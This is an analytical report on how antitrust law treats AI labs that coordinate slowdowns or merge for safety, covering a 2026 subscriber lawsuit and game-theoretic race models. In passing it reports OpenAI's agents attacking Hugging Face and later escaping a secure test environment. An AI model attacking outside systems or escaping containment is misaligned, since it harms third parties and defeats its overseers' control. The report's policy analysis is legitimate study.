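A failing lab would usually have more time than a bank. A run can destroy a solvent bank in days, and a bank that stops paying its depositors cannot stay in business. A lab knows in advance when its bills are due, and a bankruptcy court can hold off its creditors. Its model weights and code would not deteriorate in the meantime, although it could lose access to its computers, many of which belong to cloud companies that could rent them to somebody else. A government that wanted to preserve a lab could therefore lend it enough money for a few months and hold a proper auction.

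The exception is the staff, who can leave about as fast as depositors can, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. But OpenAI was solvent, and its crisis was over who controlled the company. Bank resolution laws would offer no model for that kind of crisis, since they let authorities act when a bank is failing, not when its directors and employees disagree. In a financial crisis, paying researchers bonuses to stay would be cheaper than a merger and would harm competition less.

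A lab's failure would also be less likely to spread than a bank's. Banks lend to one another, and depositors who see one bank fail start to worry about similar ones. If a lab closed, its rivals would gain many of its customers. But the companies that had built data centres for it could suffer badly. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments might be rescued to protect its suppliers and their lenders, whatever the effect on AI safety.

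The comparison is weakest in a safety emergency. The Swiss and American authorities wanted the banks to open as usual on Monday morning, while a government facing a dangerous model would want to shut systems down. The FDIC's power to close a bank and replace its managers is therefore a more useful example than the merger of UBS and Credit Suisse. A receiver with similar powers over an AI lab could first stop the training runs and secure the weights, then decide whether anyone should be allowed to buy them.

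## The 2026 slowdown talks and the lawsuit against them

Labs in a safety emergency could agree to slow down and remain separate companies. In September 2026 the heads of four labs publicly supported the idea, and within a week four of their customers sued. US law is harsher on such an agreement than on a merger in one respect, because a court can rule it illegal without considering why the labs made it.

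### From an essay to a lawsuit

By late June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thought that pausing alone would only change which lab was in front.

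Dario Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay proposes three steps:

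- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei asked labs to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

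Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reports.

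On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction, and triple damages for themselves and a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also defends the lawsuit on safety grounds, warning that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

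The Trump administration was also hostile. Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On September 29, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

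AI companies had meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption as broad, which is more than Amodei had requested in public. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

### What the subscribers would have to prove

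The complaint in *Buist* cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The subscribers allege that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", referring to Amodei's essay, the other leaders' replies and Lehane's statement. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

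This may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused their providers of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the customers had shown only similar behaviour, which each company could have chosen alone. The subscribers in *Buist* have more evidence, since the labs' leaders were openly answering one another. But welcoming a proposal is different from promising to delay a model. Altman was talking about starting work to give the public confidence in AI safety, and Lehane's statement is consistent with joint testing, which is usually lawful.

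The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. They sued six days after the essay appeared, so they would have trouble naming an improvement they should have had by then. They cannot base the case on the labs' requests to the government, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The subscribers accept this and say they do not object to the labs asking for regulation or an exemption.

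In his essay, Amodei writes that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which could help the plaintiffs. A company that improves its products slowly normally loses business to competitors, and a judge might conclude that the labs wanted to remove that risk.

The court does not appear to have ruled in the case by early December 2026. That would be normal, because defendants who waive formal delivery of a complaint have 60 days to respond, and a judge can then take months to decide whether to dismiss it. If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers could demand the messages the labs exchanged during their weeks of joint work. That prospect could discourage further talks even if the labs would eventually win.

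### Why a slowdown may be illegal whatever its purpose

US courts reserve the per se rule for agreements that almost always harm competition. Limits on output are a standard example, because companies that agree to make less of something can charge more for it. A slowdown would limit the development of new models rather than sales of existing ones, but the government has challenged that kind of agreement too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. They settled the same year, so no court ruled on whether the per se rule applied.

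The labs could argue for the rule of reason instead. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to college sports because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules, though it still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised football. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Courts have little experience with agreements to delay AI models, so the labs would have a reasonable chance on this point.

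They would then have to explain how the agreement helps competition, which *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes difficult. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Their society's code of ethics barred its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer.

The Supreme Court held that under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good, so it did not decide whether the ban made buildings safer. Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, and the Court counted safety among the qualities that improve when customers can choose. It called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions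 for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it rejected a similar argument from dentists who said they were protecting patients by refusing to give X-rays to insurers.

A possible reply is that AI is different because most of the people at risk are not customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, especially if independent tests triggered the pause. The economic reasoning is sound, since customers can pay extra for a product that is safer for them but have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so competition gives labs too little incentive to provide it. The legal argument is weaker, because the Court rejected the society's argument even though most people who cross a bridge never hired the engineer who designed it. The labs would have to rely on the scale of the possible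 harm, and a judge could answer that this is a matter for Congress.

### Which designs are safer in law

Felstead compares versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other labs are told and also pause similar work. The labs resume once they have taken adequate precautions.

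| Version | What makes the labs pause | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab has its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
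| Legal requirement | A statute or regulator orders it | None, if the labs only do what the law requires |

The mutual auditor is the most promising option that does not need a new law, but separate contracts would not fully protect the labs from a conspiracy claim. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), an appeals court found that five book publishers had conspired to raise e-book prices, although each had signed its own contract with Apple. An auditor would be in a similar position to Apple if each lab signed because it knew the others would.

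Felstead suggests that the auditor might qualify as a standard-setting body. Courts usually judge safety standards under the rule of reason, even though a standard is in effect an agreement not to sell products that fail it. But companies can abuse standards, as in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), where makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's claim stand. Labs that used an auditor would need to keep their sales staff away from it and let smaller developers take part.

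A pause works better when labs trust one another, and they will trust one another more if they have firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these measures are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge. OpenAI avoided this problem in late September by acting alone. It paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to Fortune, but no other lab was obliged to stop.

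The first step in Amodei's plan is also fairly safe. Even if every lab admitted outside evaluators, none would have promised to slow down in response to findings at another lab. The second step carries most of the risk because it includes limits on progress. Felstead thinks OpenAI's promise to assist a leading project could cause legal trouble in the US as well as the EU, because the other lab would have to accept the help.

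### Whether the law pushes labs towards merging

A merged lab would be free to slow down because the law treats it as a single firm, under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). Copperweld, a steel company, had bought the tubing manufacturer Regal. A former Regal executive then founded a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill. The mill's supplier pulled out after Copperweld sent it a warning letter. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, and damages were tripled to about $7.5 million.

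The Supreme Court reversed the verdict five to three. It compared a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary to a team of horses under a single driver. If the two could conspire with each other, a company could break the law just by organising a division as a subsidiary.

Two labs that agree to delay one model for three months could therefore face the per se rule, while a court would fully weigh the effects of a merger that permanently ended all competition between them. The penalties also differ. The Sherman Act allows fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals, although prosecutors would be unlikely to bring criminal charges over a public safety agreement. A company that proposes an illegal merger normally only has to abandon or undo it.

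There are two good reasons to treat mergers more gently, but neither fits two labs that would merge only to slow down. The first is that mergers often combine skills and equipment in useful ways, whereas an agreement to produce less usually doesn't. The second is that the government can review a large merger before it happens.

Even so, the law probably gives the largest labs only a weak incentive to merge. If five labs each have 20% of the market, the HHI is 2,000. A merger of two would raise it to 2,800, far above the level at which the agencies presume harm. The merged lab could slow down, but it would still have three competitors of the original size. To get the effect of a slowdown by four labs, all four would have to merge, which would raise the HHI to 6,800. Courts would probably not allow that. The labs would also have to keep competing until the merger closed, so *Copperweld* would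 not help them during an emergency.

The push is stronger towards partial combinations, such as a joint venture that trains frontier models for several labs. Two oil companies had combined their refining and petrol sales in the western US, and in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) the Supreme Court held that it was not illegal per se for their joint venture to set prices for both brands. By analogy, a joint venture that did all its owners' frontier research might legally be able to set its own pace. But the FTC and several states had reviewed the oil venture before it started, and they would certainly want to review one between labs.

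A looser arrangement would not work. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Court held that American football teams were legally capable of conspiring when they licensed their logos through a shared company, because each team remained a separate business with its own interests. Labs that kept their own research teams and used a joint committee to set the pace could be found to conspire for the same reason.

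### Safety as a benefit in merger review

Merging labs could argue that a safer model is a better product. Business customers, for example, would pay more for an AI agent that is less likely to leak their data or attack another company. This part of safety is a benefit in the market where the labs compete, so the agencies could count it if the labs had good evidence for it and could not get the same result without merging.

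Courts are hard to persuade, however, even when a merger would improve safety for customers. St. Luke's, a hospital group in Idaho, bought a large doctors' practice in 2012. The trial judge believed the merger would improve patients' health but still ordered St. Luke's to sell the practice, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. It said serving patients better was not enough, because the legal test was the merger's effect on competition, and the trial judge had found that St. Luke's could have improved care without buying the practice.

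Protecting the general public would be an even weaker justification. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court said that a merger that may substantially lessen competition is illegal even if a wider reckoning of "social or economic debits and credits" favors it.

Safety is therefore a weak argument in both kinds of case. It is slightly stronger in a merger case, where the labs can at least present safety as a matter of quality. To defend a slowdown, they would have to argue that customers benefit from getting better models later.

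### The case for a narrow exemption

Labs may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear long lawsuits and triple damages. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's models in 2025. Tests before release would be more useful, because a lab could still fix the model or hold it back.

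The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already offers some protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss. The Act would probably cover shared safety tests if the labs had a contract. But it excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

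Another precedent is the exemption Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar one for "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The draft seems better suited to warnings and technical help than to a pause, though labs might argue that stopping work on a dangerous model also counts as assistance.

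The agencies could act without Congress by replacing the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidance even though he distrusts the labs' motives. The old guidelines had a safe harbour for research collaborations that faced at least three comparable outside efforts. An agreement among all the leading labs would probably have failed that test. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

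Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for testing and sharing information, but much less so for limits on development. Guidance and letters also have a serious weakness: they do not bind private plaintiffs, so neither would have prevented *Buist*. Only a statute, or possibly a government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act, could reliably prevent such a lawsuit.

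### The case against an exemption

Many critics accept that AI is dangerous but do not trust the labs to decide how fast to develop it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. An agreement that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader most. It would also save every participant money on computing, so the labs would benefit as members of a cartel do, even if they sincerely care about safety.

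*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that labs can hold safety talks without one. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated and labs could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

The administration's "moat-digging" complaint is less convincing when applied to the exemption alone. If only the leaders slow down, smaller labs can catch up, which is good for competition, though bad for safety if those labs are less careful. The complaint makes more sense if the leaders also get rules that bind everyone, since a start-up would struggle more than Google to pay for audits and evaluators. The labs were asking for both the exemption and such rules, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable.

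An exemption limited to test results, incident reports and short pauses after a failed independent test would meet most of these objections. It should exclude discussion of prices, customers or ordinary release dates, and it should let an official attend the meetings. It should also expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. A general right to agree on the speed of progress would be much harder to justify, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the labs were slowing down for safety or for profit.

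### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an exemption by early December. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that some senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill, but it is unclear whether the final text will include it. The debate had made little progress by November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or existing law is enough.

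By then Amodei had turned to legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others did.

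A law that required labs to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but Amodei had warned in September of catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

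## The Racing to the Precipice model and the number of developers

Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to examine whether AI labs with fewer rivals would be more careful. In "Racing to the Precipice", one of the earliest of these models, from 2013, a merger usually lowers the risk of disaster, but only slightly unless very few labs are left.

### How the race works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe *n* teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI:

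- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.
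- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the hostility between teams. If it is 0, teams don't care who wins. If it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, a strong team can be nearly ten points ahead of a weak one, so recklessness rarely decides the race. If µ is 1, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

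Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### The simplest case, with two teams and with five

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

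- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. It values winning at s and a rival's win at s(1 − e), a difference of se, so its expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

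If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk is 50%, while five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. Lowering s improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team with four rivals has less to lose because it probably wouldn't have won anyway.

### Hostility, information and capability

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and it chooses safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win.

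Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Hostility (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

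Less hostility always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as it is here when hostility is 0.5.

More teams usually mean more risk, but the result can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In the table, five teams are safer than two under these conditions (0.5% risk against 1.3%). Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. With hostility at 1, five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 7.3.

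This reversal is a poor argument against merging frontier labs. It occurs only when the risk is already down to a few per cent and labs know little about each other. Real labs can test each other's released models, although they can only guess at the unreleased ones.

### What a merger changes

Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In the simplest case, removing one of *n* teams lowers the risk by µ/(en(n − 1)). With µ and e at 1, going from eight teams to seven lowers it by less than 2 percentage points, from five to four by 5, and from three to two by 17. A team with no competitors would choose complete safety. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few mergers, and when there are many labs, a single emergency merger would achieve little unless others followed.

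A real merger could also make the labs left outside more hostile, for example if they feared the merged lab would dominate them. The risk depends on hostility (e) multiplied by the number of labs (n), so a 25% rise in hostility would cancel the benefit of going from five labs to four.

A merger could also reveal what the labs can do, since companies have to explain a large merger to shareholders and regulators. As long as µ is no larger than e, the risk with *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, is the same as with *n* − 1 teams that know everyone's. If the teams started out that ignorant, a merger of two of them that made all capabilities public would leave the risk unchanged.

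The choice of partners matters even more. Suppose that capabilities are public, hostility is 1, and five labs have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Merger | Merged lab's capability | Leader's lead | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1 | 90% |
| First and second, no stronger together | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| First and second, stronger together | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second and third, stronger together | 0.78 | 0.02 | 98% |
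| Fourth and fifth, stronger together | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |

If the leader absorbs its closest rival, it can take more safety precautions without losing its lead. OpenAI's assist clause would bring about roughly this kind of merger. A merger of two challengers can reduce safety by creating a stronger rival to the leader. Competition authorities would usually prefer the merger of challengers, because they worry most when the two largest firms combine and least when small firms combine to catch up.

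### Adding time to the model

In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and the race ends immediately. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing capacity to spend on making its models more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower gives that research more time to find ways to prevent a catastrophe, which would ruin every lab no matter which lab it started in.

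In Gan's equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it would cut the cumulative danger by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much the labs dislike waiting. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause. The second term is the benefit of beating rivals. With three labs, the formula gives 8.3% a month. If the labs acted as one, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

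| Labs | Risk in the 2013 model (µ = 1, e = 1, no information) | Risk in Gan's model | Length of the period in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 69 months |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 28 months |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 18 months |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 15 months |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 15 months |

The figures for one lab follow from Gan's formula, because a lab without rivals faces the same choice as an industry that acts as one. The two columns of risks are close only by coincidence. Gan set the risk for three labs at 75%, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. In both models, the last mergers change the risk most. Going from five labs to four changes nothing in Gan's model, because four labs already put every computer they can into the race.

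Gan also shows that a merger is a weak substitute for a rule that binds everyone. Merging two of three labs lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while limiting all three labs' research to the level that is best for them jointly lowers it to 6%. If only one lab slows to that level, which is close to stopping, its rivals slow only a little and the risk is 57%, slightly higher than after a merger. This is a good reason to prefer a legal limit on research to a merger, provided that a government can enforce it.

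Making victory less valuable also reduces the risk. If arriving early improves a lab's chances only half as much, the risk with three labs falls to 49%, lower than with a merger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a measure to the 2013 model by having developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit.

### When two labs are left

A race between two labs can still be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The result depends on how dangerous that is:

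- If the danger is low, the firms always race.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other back.

These results apply to equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the state of safety knowledge. Restraint is more likely when safety progress is faster and when firms are more patient about profits. A lab that is running out of money is not patient, so rescuing it might encourage restraint even without a merger.

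Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether it helps for firms to know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that breaks an informal agreement can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, firms can't react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages recklessness. Real labs release models every few months and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

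*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which disaster can strike only while firms are still developing the technology. It also finds that firms push further when information about their rivals arrives more slowly. If trust between firms is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each firm would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first. Two labs in that position need a way to check on each other more than they need to merge.

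### Pooled computers

A merged lab would have both labs' computers, which could make it faster. Gan's model leaves this out, because each lab keeps its own computing capacity and a lab's computers disappear when it does. But Gan's formula for arrival dates suggests that if a lab doubled its computers and still used half of them for research, the 18-month period would shrink to about 14.4 months. The lab could instead halve the share it uses for research and keep the old pace, and in Gan's model it would want to, since its incentives have not changed. But a real lab with enormous bills for those computers might feel obliged to use them.

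The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to a real merger because it holds the industry's total resources fixed and lets each firm divide its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk from AGI rises. A merger would have the opposite effect, so pooling computers need not make the race faster overall.

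In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can then work on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a certain level, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by the others, so it may as well try to win.

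The worst deal for safety would probably be the leader buying a weak lab with a lot of computers. The weak lab wasn't setting the pace, so buying it would hardly reduce the pressure to race, and the leader would use its computers for the strongest models. Such a deal is most likely in a financial crisis, when a struggling lab's data centres may be its most valuable asset. Blocking the sale might not help much, because if the lab went bankrupt, its suppliers would rent the computers to other AI companies. A regulator could instead approve the deal on condition that the buyer used the computers only for existing customers and safety research.

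### Labs outside the deal

A merger of American labs would not bind Chinese ones. If a foreign lab is six months behind, the merged lab can spend at most six months on extra testing before it loses its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the same point about countries, arguing that even if all of a country's labs follow a common rule, its government will still fear a rival that doesn't. The paper's model assumes that the country behind learns about safety half as fast as the leader. On that assumption, a merged lab that waited too long could let a more dangerous developer finish first.

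This is a strong objection to using a merger to stop development altogether, but not to using one to gain a few months. Two labs that are level with each other have no lead to use for testing, even if every other lab is far behind. If they merged, they could use most of their joint lead over the third lab for testing.

According to an article in Lawfare, competition between the United States and China has no finish line, because AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did and a temporary lead will bring little reward. If that is right, the pressure to cut corners and the benefit of merging are both smaller than all these models imply.

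Announcing a merger could itself lead labs outside it to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a lab that must decide whether to publish evidence that its model is dangerous. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the lab has made progress, which under some conditions leads a competitor to speed up. Ding mentions a real case in which OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

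An emergency merger would be a much stronger sign of a powerful model than a warning would, since two labs would be unlikely to merge within days over a weak one. Ding finds that letting labs report some dangers confidentially can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Labs could report a dangerous model this way, but they could not keep a merger secret for long.

### Whether rivals compete on safety

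American courts generally assume that competition improves products, including their safety. The models above mostly leave this out, because customers in them do not choose a lab for being careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a version of this effect. Teams in a long race earn money each round in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing for that round. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it can expect to earn less than a careful team when the chance of discovery is above one third, not counting the cost of the precautions.

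Competition could therefore reward labs for preventing problems that customers notice, such as an AI agent that leaks their files. It rewards them much less for preventing a rare catastrophe, because people may not discover that precautions were missing until it happens. A merger could then make everyday safety worse but improve protection against catastrophes.

A merged lab would not necessarily be careful either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit, as a merged company would. Competition can make both firms release a technology too early, especially if being first brings a large advantage. But it can also make them release too late, because each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A merger could correct both mistakes from the companies' point of view.

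The release date that suits the merged company may still not suit the public. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's timing matches society's interest only when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals the benefit to consumers divided by its profit. Suppose that a disaster would cost society $100 billion and the company would pay $10 billion of that. The harm it doesn't pay for is nine times the harm it does, so consumers would have to gain nine times as much as the company. If they gained only three times as much, the company would be too willing to release the model. A merger would need to come with greater legal liability or outside control over releases, which would also give some protection against one company having too much power.

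### Experiments with people and AI agents

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

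People chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. If labs behave the same way, a merger that puts one lab far ahead would make the leader more careful and the others more reckless. The others' recklessness would matter little if only the winner could cause a disaster, as in the 2013 model, but a lot if any lab could.

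This is suggestive evidence at best. The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis, after Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Every race also had two players, so the experiment can't show what removing a competitor does. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play a similar game in groups of three to five and found no consistent effect of group size. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

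### What the study of banks suggests

Economists have far more data on whether competition makes banks take risks, but they still disagree. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that a bank with little competition is careful because it has a valuable business to lose. Deregulation had made American banking more competitive, and he found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

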